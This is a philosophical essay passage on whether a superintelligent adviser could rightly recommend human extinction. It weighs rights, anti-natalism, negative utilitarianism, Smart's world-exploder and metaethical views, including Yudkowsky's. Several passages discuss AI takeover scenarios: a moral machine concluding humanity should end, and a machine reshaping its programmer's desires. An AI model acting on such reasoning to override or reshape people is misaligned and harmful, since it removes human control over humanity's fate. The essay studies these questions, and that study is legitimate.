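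Part of the answer is that if people live out their lives and have no children, the total is 50 rather than 0. As long as existing people's lives are worth living, having no children is better than killing even by consequentialist standards, so following the rule against killing doesn't make the outcome worse.

Something is lost if people refuse to stay childless. A defender of rights can accept this and still deny that we may kill people to improve a total. Rights limit what each of us may do to another person, and they don't give everyone the goal of reducing the number of violations. Similarly, you should generally keep your promise to a friend even if breaking it would cause two strangers to keep theirs.

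Many defenders of rights also accept that a right can be overridden when enough is at stake. If later generations faced nothing but agony, these defenders might not be able to rule out killing completely, but they would still require the superintelligence to try every less drastic option first.

### Three endings compared

Benatar makes the same division between acceptable and unacceptable ways for humanity to end. In a "killing-extinction", someone or something kills everyone. In a "dying-extinction", people die as they would have anyway and no new people replace them. He thinks bringing about a killing-extinction would be wrong even though the empty world would be better.

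Benatar also admits that a dying-extinction could be very hard on the last generation, who would be old with nobody younger to feed or nurse them. He therefore considers a "phased extinction", in which people have some children to make the end easier. But he believes that coming into existence would harm every one of these children. If each generation were half the size of the one before, starting from 8 billion people, about 8 billion more people would be born.

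This table compares three endings. "Better" and "worse" compare the outcome with humanity continuing, while "wrong" and "permissible" describe the act. In the last column, everyone freely chooses not to have children, and nobody alive is worse off for it.

| Theory | Violent killing | Painless killing | Unanimous childlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow person-affecting view | Worse | Worse, if death harms the one who dies | Not worse |
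| Total utilitarianism, if future lives are good | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Total utilitarianism, if future lives are bad enough | Better | Better | Better |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | Better, if it causes less suffering than it prevents | Better | Better |
| Final value of humanity, or unfinished business | Worse | Worse | Worse in one way |
| A right not to be killed | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
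| Scanlon's contractualism | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| Benatar's anti-natalism | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible, and better |

The condition on painless killing in the first row comes from Epicurus, who argued that death can't be bad for us because we no longer exist when it happens. If he was right, a sudden and painless death for everyone would be worse for nobody, so it would not be bad on the narrow person-affecting view. Most philosophers reply that death harms people by depriving them of the good years they would otherwise have had. Comparing a shorter life with a longer one is easier to make sense of than comparing a life with never existing, because the same person exists in both cases.

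Total utilitarianism implies that if future lives would be good, everyone choosing not to have children is almost as bad as killing everyone. Suppose later generations would have 100,000 units of welfare and people now alive would have 50. Choosing not to have children loses 100,000 units, and painless killing loses 100,050, only 0.05% more. A reader who finds this absurd may doubt the theory, or may conclude that it measures only outcomes and that something else explains why killing is so much worse.

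Strict negative utilitarianism implies that killing everyone painlessly is better than everyone choosing not to have children, because killing also prevents any suffering left in the lives of people who already exist. Total utilitarianism implies the opposite if those lives are worth living. Both theories can therefore imply that humanity should end but differ on whether the people alive now should live out their lives first.

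### What the argument from human benefit can say about a harmless ending

If the argument from human benefit relies on the narrow person-affecting view, its defender has a strong objection to killing, because everyone who would have had more good years loses them. But on the same view, there is nothing bad about everyone choosing not to have children, because the people who make that choice lose nothing and people who never exist can't lose anything. The defender can still say that the adviser is wrong to call this ending good, but not that it would be bad.

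Even the first claim fails if the last generation gains anything from not having children. Suppose each member has a lifetime welfare of 60 without children and would have had 59 with them, perhaps because they dislike the work of raising a family. Childlessness is then better for everyone who exists and worse for nobody, so the no-beneficiary premise is false and the narrow view implies that the end of humanity is an improvement. On that view, the happiness of 500 trillion possible people would not count against a one-unit gain for each person now alive.

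The defender might answer that the last generation would not gain, because they would be lonely, short of help in old age and unable to see much point in their work. This is probably true without a superintelligence to look after them, but with one, most of the practical hardships could disappear. Some people would still find it unbearable to be among the last, but they would presumably not choose it, so the ending would not be unanimous.

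So the defender has to choose, and one option is to accept that a painless, voluntary end to humanity would not be bad. Narveson accepted this and concluded that we have no obligation to keep the species going. His position is consistent, and it still condemns every plan that involves killing people who want to live. But it will disappoint anyone who hoped the argument would show that humanity ought to survive.

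The defender's other option is to accept that something can have value without benefiting any existing person. If the defender counts the happiness of people who would otherwise be born, their misery must count too, so the adviser's forecast of how they would fare becomes relevant. If the defender appeals instead to the value of humanity itself or of its unfinished work, they accept that something can make an outcome better without benefiting anyone, which the benefit premise denies.

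## Whether morality could demand what all humans would reject

A defender who can't show that extinction would be worse for anyone may instead question the adviser's use of the word "morality". People developed moral ideas and live by them, so a "morality" that called for the end of all people might seem to be something other than morality. In the argument from human benefit, the last part of the conclusion is that the adviser may not be talking about morality at all. If that is correct, nobody has to compare the welfare of hens, machines and future people.

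### Origin, valuing and benefit

The claim that morality comes from humans can mean several things. It may mean only that moral concepts arose among humans, which is almost certainly true, but the same is true of arithmetic. People probably began to count to keep track of animals and goods, yet the number of Jupiter's moons doesn't depend on whether counting them benefits anyone.

The remark may also mean that things are good only because humans value them, or would if they knew the facts and thought carefully. Or it may mean that things are good only because they benefit humans, which is the claim the argument depends on.

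Valuing and benefit are easy to confuse, because people usually value what benefits them. Let V(x) mean "human beings would value x after careful reflection", and let G, H and B have their earlier meanings. The claim about valuing is that, for every x, G(x) if and only if V(x). The claim about benefit is that if G(x), then there is some y such that H(y) and B(x, y). To get from the first claim to the second, we need a further premise:

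For every x, if V(x), then there is some y such that H(y) and B(x, y).

According to this premise, people would value only what benefits some human being. That misdescribes people, who can want a species to survive in a place no one will visit. If everyone would still want this after careful reflection, then by the claim about valuing, the species' survival is good even if no human being benefits from it. By the same reasoning, if people would come to value the end of humanity after reflection, it would be good whether or not it benefited any of them.

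### Unwelcome truths under moral realism

Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. If it is correct, everyone could be wrong about an ethical question, just as everyone was once wrong about what the stars are made of. People might also dislike the truth when they learned it.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, mention this possibility while criticizing the usual argument that a superintelligence might destroy humanity. They think a machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and perhaps improve them. An ethical machine would then seem to pose no such danger, unless ending the human species was the most ethical thing to do. They write that this proposition has some arguments in its favour, "e.g., in an evolutionary framework", and that acting on it might not involve harming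 any humans. They do not explain the arguments, and they say they do not wish to advocate the position.

Häggström replies that objective morality would protect people from a badly designed machine only if there were moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and any such agent that knew them would act on them. He calls this combination of disputed claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Even if all three were true, people would be safe only if the moral truth did not require their extinction. If hedonistic utilitarianism were true, for example, a machine that obeyed it would turn everyone into hedonium.

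Müller and Cannon also say that people who warn about AI do not think human extinction would be ethically best and merely sad for humans. Häggström thinks they overlook Bostrom, whose proposal to keep one galaxy for people comes close to that position. It does come close, although Bostrom was considering what to do if a particular moral theory were true. The two sides disagree about how dangerous AI is, but they agree that moral realism does not settle what morality demands. A realist who thinks morality could never demand extinction needs an argument about its content, such as one for the human premise.

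### Yudkowsky's stone tablet

In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, recalls that in 1999 he thought morality might require the extermination of the human species. He saw no virtue in taking a stand against morality if it did. He believed at the time that he knew nothing about morality and that a superintelligence would work it out.

He later decided that this belief made no sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson about someone who thinks that "beavers" live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds. This person has no beliefs about beavers, because no one can be wrong about beavers without being right about something that makes them beavers. In the same way, someone who knew nothing about right and wrong could not have any beliefs about them, even false ones.

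This is a good reason to reject the idea that people are completely ignorant about morality, but it does little to rule out the adviser's recommendation. People can be right that agony is bad and that promises matter, and still be wrong about whether humanity should continue. If the adviser argued from the premise that agony is bad, it would be starting with something people already believe.

In *The Moral Void* (2008), Yudkowsky asks readers who think the universe itself contains a moral law to imagine finding the stone tablet that records it and reading that pain is good. He asks why they should listen to the tablet and what they would have wanted it to say instead, and suggests that perhaps they should just do what they wanted it to say. He thinks most people would drag a child off a railway track even if they had no moral justification for it.

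He worries that believing in an outside authority can stop people from using their moral judgement. In 1966 the psychologist Georges Tamarin gave 1,066 Israeli schoolchildren the biblical story in which Joshua's army destroys Jericho and kills everyone in it, and 66% approved of what the Israelites did. In a control group of 168, who read the same story about a General Lin in ancient China, 7% approved. The second story left out the children's own people as well as their religion, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to loyalty to the Israelites.

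A reader who commented on the post gave the realist's answer. If the tablet said that pain was good, he would conclude that his intuition was wrong, because following the true morality is "what 'morality' means". He added that if he could write his own tablet, so could a psychopath. He is right that hoping for a moral truth is no evidence for it, but he would also need some reason to think that the tablet recorded the true morality. *Could Anything Be Right?* makes this point with a tablet that says "Thou shalt murder" without justification. As with Warnock's example of the forbidden stone, nothing suggests that the tablet has anything to do with morality.

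Unlike a bare inscription, the adviser can give reasons. If it points to the suffering of future children, people can't dismiss its advice without saying what is wrong with that reason.

### Morality as a fixed question

Yudkowsky's own theory ties morality to human minds without reducing it to whatever people happen to want. According to *The Meaning of Right* (2008), "right" stands for an enormous question that people carry in their brains and can't write down. It includes whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and in control of their lives, and whether justice has been served. It also includes the arguments that would change people's minds if they heard them.

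Yudkowsky thinks this is enough to make moral judgements true or false. He imagines someone whose brain automatically sorts groups of objects by the remainder when their number is divided by five. To her, a group of 17 things looks like a group of 2 in one respect, because both leave a remainder of 2. The remainder isn't an extra physical property of the group, but she is correct about it. Similarly, an action can really be right even though rightness is only the answer to the question in people's heads.

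The word "right" refers to the question you are asking now, and that question stays the same when people's desires change. If someone slipped you a pill that made you want to kill, killing still wouldn't be right. By the same reasoning, an empty world could be terrible by the human standard even though nobody would be there to apply it.

*Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) explains this with two calculators. When you press 2, + and 3, one is designed to calculate 2 + 3, and the other is designed to calculate what it will itself output. The first can make a mistake, but the second can't, because whatever it displays is correct. Yudkowsky thinks people who ask what is right are like the first calculator.

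Yudkowsky shows why this matters with the example of a machine built to give its programmer what he wants. It scores 20 points if the programmer weakly wants X and there are 20 units of X, and 60 points if he strongly wants Y and there are 30 units of Y. If Y is easier to make, the machine will alter the programmer to want Y, even if Y is iron atoms. An adviser that took "right" to mean "whatever people end up wanting" could likewise justify extinction by changing people until they wanted it, but on Yudkowsky's theory their new desire would not make it right.

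Honest persuasion is harder to classify. Yudkowsky allows that arguments may change people's deepest values, and even what they count as a moral argument. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord asks what determines the question a person is asking when she uses the word "should". If it is what she would want after hearing all the best arguments, and her preferences later change, he asks whether "should" meant something different to her before the change or whether she was wrong at one of the two times. A woman who rejects extinction now but would accept it after fifty years of excellent arguments needs an answer to this before she can say whether the adviser is right.

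### Whether reflection could lead people to endorse their end

Metzinger's scenario tests such theories because it assumes no moral facts. He holds that normative sentences, such as "one should always minimize suffering", are neither true nor false. His machine starts from moral intuitions people already have, looks for the best way to make them consistent, and tries to work out what is in people's interest. Even so, he predicts that most people could never accept its conclusion, however good its arguments were, and would immediately declare war on the machine.

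Making someone's values consistent doesn't by itself produce the machine's conclusion. Suppose a woman believes that:

1. A future in which suffering outweighs everything good should not happen.
2. If humanity continues, suffering will outweigh everything good.
3. Humanity should continue.

She can't be right about all three, but logic alone doesn't determine which she should give up. The machine would have her give up the third. If she is much more confident of the third than of the first, she might instead give up the first and conclude that other things can matter more than suffering. She could also ask for better evidence for the second.

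What a person would do under ideal conditions depends on what those conditions change. Almost everyone would agree that they should correct false beliefs about how often people suffer. Metzinger's "existence bias" is a harder case. If the will to live distorts people's judgement, careful reflection should remove its influence. But if people value continuing to live, removing the will to live would be more like giving them Yudkowsky's pill. A theorist has to decide whether the will to live is a bias or a value before working out what people would endorse, and that decision may determine the answer.

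People might also reach different conclusions. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, a small minority already thought that extinction would be good. Some of them may have been careless or misinformed, but some might not change their minds after reflection. In that case, a theory based on what "humans" would endorse would need a way to decide whose reflection counts.

Under these theories, if every human would still reject extinction after learning all the facts and hearing every argument, extinction would not be good, and an adviser that recommended it would be mistaken. Moral realism does not guarantee this. But the adviser would be mistaken because of what people value, and they might value the survival of their culture or species even if no one benefited from it. Present opinion can't show what everyone would think after such reflection, since opinions can change, as they did about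 slavery.

Someone who denies that there are moral facts can still argue about extinction. Häggström, who is very sceptical of moral realism, says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily. He cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who says he is just as certain as any realist that stomping on babies is wrong. People who share Metzinger's view could be just as certain that humanity should continue, though they could no longer say that the adviser has misdescribed the moral facts.

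### Constructivism and the function of morality

Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what follows from the standpoint of beings who already value things. They disagree about how much all such standpoints have in common.

Sharon Street thinks that a person's reasons depend on what follows from her own values and the facts, so people with different values may have different reasons. She accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who valued torturing people above all else, would have reason to torture them. Similarly, a consistent person who cared most about preventing suffering might have reason to welcome the end of humanity, while her neighbour had reason to oppose it. On this view, the adviser would be wrong to say that everyone must agree with it, but it may be right that some people have reason to.

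Street also argues that evolution is a problem for moral realists. Natural selection strongly favoured creatures that cared about surviving and raising their young, whether or not these things were good independently of what anyone valued. A realist who opposes extinction because its badness seems obvious therefore has to explain why evolution would have led people to the truth. Street's own view avoids this problem because it doesn't require people's values to match an independent truth.

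Korsgaard expects more agreement. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that people who act for reasons treat their own ends as worth pursuing, and so must value their own humanity, meaning their capacity to choose ends. She thinks this commits them to valuing the same capacity in everyone else. If the argument works, no one can consistently regard people as worthless, and it rules out killing them for the sake of a better total. But like Theunissen's argument about the capacity to have ends, it gives no clear reason to create more people.

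Other philosophers define morality by what it does for a society. J. L. Mackie thought it counteracts people's limited sympathies, and Philip Kitcher describes ethics as a social technology that began as a way to deal with failures of altruism. If morality exists to help people live together, a rule that requires ending all human life seems to defeat that purpose.

However, what something is for doesn't always settle what people can do with it. The members of a chess club can vote to dissolve it, and this is still the club's decision, even though the club exists to promote chess. Kitcher himself thinks ethics can acquire new functions as people solve old problems. The Shakers, a Christian sect that began in the eighteenth century, required all their members to be celibate and relied on converts and adopted children to continue. If everyone had joined, humanity would have died out. Many outsiders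 thought the rule was mistaken, but it was still plainly a moral rule, and it was part of a way of life in which people cooperated closely.

A functional theory can therefore explain why most moral codes forbid killing and protect children, since a society without such rules would soon be in trouble. It gives much less reason to think that no moral code could require its followers to stop having children.

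### The open question and Moral Twin Earth

The defender may answer that, whatever morality is for, human benefit is part of what "moral" means. Moore's open question argument tests claims of this kind. If "good" meant "pleasant", anyone who understood the words would see at once that whatever is pleasant is good, just as they see that bachelors are unmarried. But people can understand both words and still wonder whether pleasure is always good.

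The same is true of human benefit. Suppose the last human on Earth spends his final hour freeing a fox from a trap and gets nothing out of it. We can ask whether this was good even though it benefited no human being. Someone who answers yes may be wrong, but they haven't misunderstood the word "good".

Moore's test has limits, because a definition can be correct without being obvious. Yudkowsky thinks "Is this right?" stands for a question so long that nobody could recognize it written out. This would explain why every short definition of "right" seems doubtful. His view doesn't help the defender much, though, because the parts of the question he lists include justice as well as happiness and survival.

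Two words can also refer to the same thing even if they differ in meaning. People in 1750 understood the word "water" without knowing that water is H₂O. Some realists think goodness is a natural property that people could discover in a similar way. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, quote David Brink's suggestion that moral properties are "those which bear upon the maintenance and flourishing of human organisms". This is close to the human premise, but Brink treats it as something a realist might claim and leaves the details to whichever moral theory best fits all our beliefs.

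Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles for new wave moral semantics*, revived Moore's argument against realists of this kind, who hold that "good" refers to whatever natural property guides a community's use of the word. Their thought experiment, which Freiman (2014) describes in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, starts from an example by Hilary Putnam. On Putnam's Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. When a visitor from Earth learns this, she stops objecting that the inhabitants are wrong about "water", because they are using the word for something else.

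Moral Twin Earth is also almost identical to Earth. Its inhabitants use "good" and "right" to guide their actions and judge one another, as we do. But they feel guilt more strongly and sympathy less strongly, so the properties that guide their use of these words fit a theory of duties, while those that guide ours fit a theory about good consequences. When the two groups meet, each thinks the other is mistaken about what is right, rather than concluding that they have been discussing different things.

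Suppose the adviser takes the place of the Twin Earthlings, and its use of "good" follows the welfare of all sentient beings, while people's use follows human benefit. The adviser says that the end of humanity would be good, and Mara says that it wouldn't. If "good" refers only to what guides each speaker's use of it, both statements could be true. Horgan and Timmons give the example of two people from different countries who disagree about whether "the national president" is a crook, then find that they mean different presidents. But Mara wouldn't be satisfied to learn that the adviser was using "good" in its own way, because it is telling her what people ought to do, and she thinks they ought not to do it. Horgan and Timmons call a theory "chauvinistic" if it turns real disagreements of this kind into misunderstandings.

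The example relies on intuitions about how people would respond, and Jorn Sonderholm argues that these intuitions are unreliable. Horgan and Timmons defend them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Elliott and Isserow argue that philosophers who define moral terms in ordinary, non-moral language have no special difficulty explaining disagreements between communities. If they are right, Moral Twin Earth may fail as an objection to such definitions. That would not help the defender, because Mara and the adviser would still be disagreeing about morality.

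Freiman proposes a reply that gives human beings a larger role. Following Geach, he says that what counts as good always depends on the kind of thing being judged, and that a morally good human being is one who is good as a human being. Facts about human nature then determine what moral goodness is. This connects morality to humanity, as the defender wanted, but it concerns what makes people good, and the end of humanity is an event. The defender therefore also has to show that a good human being would never choose to be among the last humans.

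### Foot on the limits of moral concepts

In *Moral Beliefs* (1958), Foot made the best case for limiting what can count as morality. She argued that people can't apply evaluative words to whatever they like. A man can't be proud of the sky, for example, unless he somehow thinks of it as his own achievement. Nor can anyone sensibly call clasping one's hands three times in an hour a good action, unless some background gives it a point. Foot thought that moral virtues must be connected with human good and harm.

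Her examples are persuasive. If the adviser recommended ending humanity because the number of living people was not prime, without further explanation, people could justifiably say that this wasn't a moral reason. They wouldn't need to refute it, just as they wouldn't need to refute someone who disapproved of clasped hands.

But the adviser's main arguments pass Foot's test. Metzinger's machine appeals to suffering, which is clearly a human harm. Foot's test limits the kinds of consideration that can support a moral claim, but it doesn't settle which side they support. The adviser could be badly wrong about how much people suffer, or about how much their happiness counts, and still be making a moral argument.

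An appeal to the good of hens or artificial minds has no direct connection with human good, so a strict reading of Foot's limit would exclude it. That reading is too narrow for the way people talk. Campaigners against bear-baiting said it was cruel to the bears, and their opponents understood them without having to learn a new meaning of "wrong". A limit that counted any creature's good or harm would fit ordinary speech much better, but it would also allow May's and Shiller's arguments.

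Foot's later work doesn't help the defender either. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she compared the evaluation of people with that of other living things. An oak with shallow roots, for example, is defective because oaks need deep ones. Reproduction is important to every species, and Foot thought that being unable to reproduce is a defect in a human being. But she thought that choosing to be childless, or even celibate, need not be bad, because the human good differs from the good of plants and animals. She was writing about individuals, and a choice that is innocent for one person may not be innocent when everyone makes it, as Sidgwick thought. But whether it is still innocent then is a moral question, and we can't answer it from the meaning of "moral".

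## What would refute a theory that endorses human extinction

The meaning of "moral" doesn't prevent a moral theory from calling for the end of humanity, but there may be other reasons to reject a theory that does. A person who rejects the adviser's theory could be making any of these claims:

1. No coherent moral theory can endorse the end of humanity.
2. No true moral theory endorses it.
3. Nobody could be justified in acting on a theory that endorsed it.

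The first claim is the most ambitious, and the second follows from it, because a true theory has to be coherent. The third leaves open which theory is true. People who happened to hold the true moral theory might still lack good enough grounds for acting on it, just as a doctor who guesses the correct diagnosis may not be justified in amputating a leg. If the argument from human benefit is sound, it establishes the second claim.

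### A coherent theory that endorses extinction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) broadly describes moral theorizing as an attempt to give a systematic account of morality. We can call such an account coherent if it meets three conditions. It must be consistent, so it never implies both that one option is better than another and that it isn't. It must be complete enough to rank the options people face. And it must treat like cases alike, giving the same rank to options that match in every respect it counts as important.

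Consider a theory that ranks worlds by total suffering and tells people to choose the available world with the least. If S(w) is the total suffering in world w, then:

w₁ is better than w₂ if and only if S(w₁) < S(w₂)

In world A humanity continues, and the total is 500. In world B the people now alive have no children, and the total is 200. The theory ranks B above A, so it endorses extinction.

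The theory is consistent because 200 can't be both less and more than 500, and a ranking by "less than" can't be circular. It is complete because, for any two totals, either one is smaller or they are equal. It treats like cases alike because it depends only on the total, regardless of who suffers. One counterexample refutes a claim about all coherent theories, so the first claim is false. Metzinger similarly thinks people can describe his scenario without contradiction.

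If no single number can measure all the suffering in a world, the theory rests on a false assumption, but that doesn't make it incoherent. Coherence also gives the adviser no advantage, since a theory that ranks worlds by the number of living people meets the same conditions and always ranks survival above extinction.

A defender could also require a coherent theory to fit people's firmest moral judgements. The suffering theory might well fail that test, but the objection would then be to the theory's truth, because it conflicts with something we have reason to believe.

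### The benevolent world-exploder

The best-known attack of this kind is aimed at negative utilitarianism. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, imagined a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon is bound to reduce suffering. The ruler therefore has a duty to use it, if the theory is true. Smart called this ruler the "benevolent world-exploder". His argument is a reductio, which refutes a theory by deriving something unacceptable from it:

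1. If negative utilitarianism is true, the ruler ought to use the weapon.
2. The ruler ought not to use the weapon.
3. So negative utilitarianism is false.

For the second step, Smart says only that "we should assuredly regard such an action as wicked". He assumes that a strong moral intuition about a case can count against a general principle.

Many philosophers would defend that assumption with John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, people start with the moral judgements they make in circumstances suited to careful thought, look for principles that fit them, and revise the judgements or the principles where they conflict. Not every intuition qualifies as a starting point. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* notes that people readily reject judgements they know to rest on bad information, faulty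 deductions or personal interest.

Self-interest may bias our judgment of Smart's ruler, because we would all be among the victims. We can correct for this by imagining the weapon on a distant planet whose mostly happy inhabitants we will never meet. Blowing them up still seems wicked, so fear for ourselves can't fully explain our judgment.

Smart was responding to Karl Popper, who had proposed "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" to replace the greatest happiness. Smart admitted that the example doesn't quite work against Popper, because Popper also held that people should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny, and a ruler who kills everyone is presumably a tyrant. But Smart thought those principles rest on the misery that intolerance and tyranny cause in the long run, and the explosion would leave no one to suffer it. His brother, J. J. C. Smart (1989), in a paper also called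 *Negative utilitarianism*, thought that a charitable reader shouldn't take Popper for this kind of negative utilitarian.

Negative utilitarians can reply that in practice the weapon wouldn't minimize suffering, because wild animals would go on suffering without us, or because creatures that suffer might evolve again. This may be true, but the example stipulates that the weapon would minimize suffering. They can also reply that people do best by following ordinary rules against killing. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, is sympathetic to the theory but rejects this reply, because the theory still counts killing everyone as right if it would minimize suffering.

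Knutsson prefers to defend the verdict. He thinks killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, and gives the examples of a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill and a person putting down an injured animal. The comparison is weak because shooting the attacker stops a threat and killing the animal spares it agony, whereas most of the ruler's victims are neither threatening anybody nor in agony.

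Knutsson also denies that the victims lose any happiness. In his own experience, he finds relief and excitement even at moments of great achievement, but nothing above neutral. If nobody's experience is ever above neutral, Smart can't condemn the ruler for destroying happiness. Many people would report otherwise, and Knutsson accepts that the dispute may come down to a fundamental judgement about how to classify experiences.

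Another option is to change the theory. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) replaces the hedonistic theory of value with one based on needs, including a need for autonomy. The need for autonomy gives a reason to condemn the ruler, who overrides everyone's choices, but not to condemn a last generation that freely chooses to have no children.

Smart's argument has the same limit. The ruler seems wicked because he kills everybody, and few people would call a couple wicked for staying childless. Someone can therefore accept the reductio against negative utilitarianism as a theory of right action and still rank worlds by how little suffering they contain. If that person also recognizes a right not to be killed, Smart's example doesn't count against their view.

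### Killing everyone to replace them

Smart thought that ordinary utilitarianism does better because it counts the happiness in the lives the weapon would destroy. Knutsson answers that it faces a parallel charge, since it requires killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings if that would raise total welfare. He points out that Dale Jamieson described a version of this argument in 1984, and that philosophers have barely mentioned it since, though they still cite the world-exploder.

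In the following example, all the killing is painless.

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |
| Kill and replace them | 1,100 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Kill them without replacement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative utilitarian must choose the last option and an ordinary utilitarian the second, so everyone now alive dies on either theory. Both theories also have uncomfortable implications for a paradise without suffering. If replacements would be happier in total but would sometimes suffer, ordinary utilitarianism requires replacing the inhabitants, whereas negative utilitarianism forbids it. But on Knutsson's definition, an act is right if no alternative leaves less suffering, so negative utilitarianism permits killing the inhabitants and leaving nothing in their place. Letting happiness break ties would fix this only if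 the inhabitants never suffered at all, since even slight suffering would mean the options were no longer tied.

Ordinary utilitarians might answer that their theory requires killing everyone in fewer situations. Knutsson replies that nobody has explained how to count possible situations. This is fair, but the theories also differ in a way that doesn't require counting. Smart's ruler needs only a weapon, while the ordinary utilitarian needs either successors ready to live better or a future that would be bad on balance. This requirement offers some protection now, but a superintelligence might be able to supply the successors.

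J. J. C. Smart thought that an ordinary utilitarian could favor destroying the world only if they believed, like Schopenhauer, that sentient beings are mostly more miserable than happy. He overlooked the possibility that happier beings might replace those destroyed, or that people now alive might be happy but later generations won't be.

Some utilitarians would accept the verdict. Torbjörn Tännsjö has written that people should rejoice with the happier beings who may one day take our place, but Knutsson knows of no passage where Tännsjö endorses killing people to make room for them. Utilitarians can also question the intuition that such killing is wrong. Tännsjö thinks we are reluctant to have a surgeon kill one patient and use the organs to save five because we evolved an aversion to using physical force, which he considers morally irrelevant. Knutsson observes that this explanation would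 weaken the intuition against the negative utilitarian's killing just as much.

So Knutsson seems right that the world-exploder case alone gives no reason to prefer ordinary utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism. But his argument doesn't make either theory more plausible, and a defender of the argument from human benefit can conclude that both are false.

### A test without killing

Smart's example mixes the value of an outcome with the wrongness of killing, so a better test of the adviser's values would leave killing out. In *Against negative utilitarianism*, Gustafsson (2022) concedes that many objections to the theory have counterparts against ordinary utilitarianism, but he offers a new objection that he thinks has no counterpart. It compares two outcomes in which the same people live equally long. In the first, everyone has a century of pure bliss and then a pinprick. In the second,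 one person endures a century of torture and everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain.

If each pinprick counts as 1 unit of suffering and the torture as a billion, then two billion blissful lives with one pinprick each contain two billion units, while the outcome with the torture contains one billion. Negative utilitarianism therefore implies that the torture outcome is better, even though the blissful one seems better for everyone, including the person worst off.

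Magnus Vinding answers in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”* that the problem comes from adding up pinpricks. Without the bliss, ordinary utilitarianism also prefers the torture to the pinpricks. A view on which no number of pinpricks can be as bad as torture avoids this result in both cases. Vinding also proposes a counterpart in which ordinary utilitarianism would accept one person's century of torture if enough other people got lives of tiny pains balanced by equal tiny pleasures, with two extra tiny pleasures at the end, instead of neutral lives that end in one tiny pain.

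Gustafsson anticipated such a case. He says that if the pleasures match the pains in intensity, the pleasures outweigh the pains, and anyone who finds this unintuitive is probably imagining the pleasures as too weak. Vinding objects that this begs the question, since the two theories disagree about whether a pleasure can make up for an equally intense pain. He is right about that, but Gustafsson's original example is still a problem for the strict theory, because a preference for torture over universal bliss is very hard to accept. The example doesn't refute Vinding's own kind of view, which gives extreme suffering priority over everything milder.

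### When a verdict can refute a theory

Any reductio can be reversed. The adviser may argue that extinction would be better because its theory is true, and a critic may argue that the theory is false because extinction would not be better. Both arguments are valid. But someone can't consistently be 60% confident in the theory and 90% confident that its verdict is wrong, because the two claims can't both be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%.

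It is reasonable to give up the theory if our judgement about the case has support that doesn't depend on already rejecting the theory. The judgement that Smart's ruler acts wickedly has such support. It fits what nearly everyone thinks about smaller killings, and many people drawn to negative utilitarianism share it, because they came to the theory out of concern for victims and the ruler makes everyone a victim.

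A person begs the question by relying on a premise that nobody who doubts the conclusion has reason to accept. If the adviser recommends extinction for the sake of hens, the defender who replies that this must be wrong because it benefits no human being has only restated the human premise. Someone who says, without further support, that the theory must be false because humanity ought to survive also begs the question.

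The judgement that humanity should continue also has to be about the case in dispute. Most people who hold it are imagining a future somewhat like the present. If the adviser forecasts that almost everyone born after next year will live in agony, that judgement may be little evidence about whether the adviser is right, and a critic would do better to challenge the forecast.

Changing the details of a case can show what causes an intuition. *Negative Utility Monsters* does this with Nozick's utility monster, which gains enormously from other people's sacrifices. The objection to helping the monster is much weaker if the monster starts out suffering massively. Similarly, if the end of humanity no longer horrifies us when we imagine it happening without anyone dying early, then our horror was mainly at killing.

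A defender of an unwelcome theory might say that people's intuitions about such cases are unreliable because people can't grasp the huge numbers involved. Knutsson replies that we can describe the cases with fewer people and ordinary levels of happiness or suffering. If killing forty happy islanders to replace them with forty slightly happier ones is plainly wrong, large numbers can't be what misleads us.

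### Refutations that fail

An outcome can be good without anyone judging it good. If a village doctor prevents an epidemic and nobody ever learns that one was coming, the outcome is better even though nobody thinks so. The common objection that nobody would be left to find extinction good therefore doesn't refute a theory that endorses it. The same reasoning would also imply that extinction isn't bad, because nobody would be left to find it bad either.

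Others say that "good" means "good for humans". That is open to doubt, but even if it's true, a definition can't settle what to do. The adviser could stop using the word and say that people ought to prefer the world with less suffering. The defender would then need a reason other than the definition why they ought not to.

A third response, that the thought is monstrous and so must be confused, fails because a wicked judgement can still be intelligible. A plan to work prisoners to death contains no contradiction, and people condemn it because they understand it. Smart argued against negative utilitarianism because it permits "certain absurd and even wicked moral judgments". Horror at such judgements may be evidence that a theory is false, but it isn't evidence that the theory makes no sense.

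A morality that ends all moral agents doesn't defeat itself just because no one would remain to follow it. Some duties end when people fulfil them. For example, a borrower who repays a loan has no further duty to repay it, but that doesn't make the duty self-defeating.

Finally, pointing out that it would be dangerous for people to believe the theory, as critics sometimes do, does not refute it. True beliefs can be dangerous too, as knowledge of how to culture anthrax is. Knutsson complains that talk of destroying the world makes the negative utilitarian look like a dangerous fanatic. The danger may be real, and it would be a good reason to keep believers away from weapons.

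### What each side has to show

The argument from human benefit establishes its conclusion only if the benefit premise, the human premise and the no-beneficiary premise are all true and the key words mean the same thing throughout. Even if each premise were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all three were true would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

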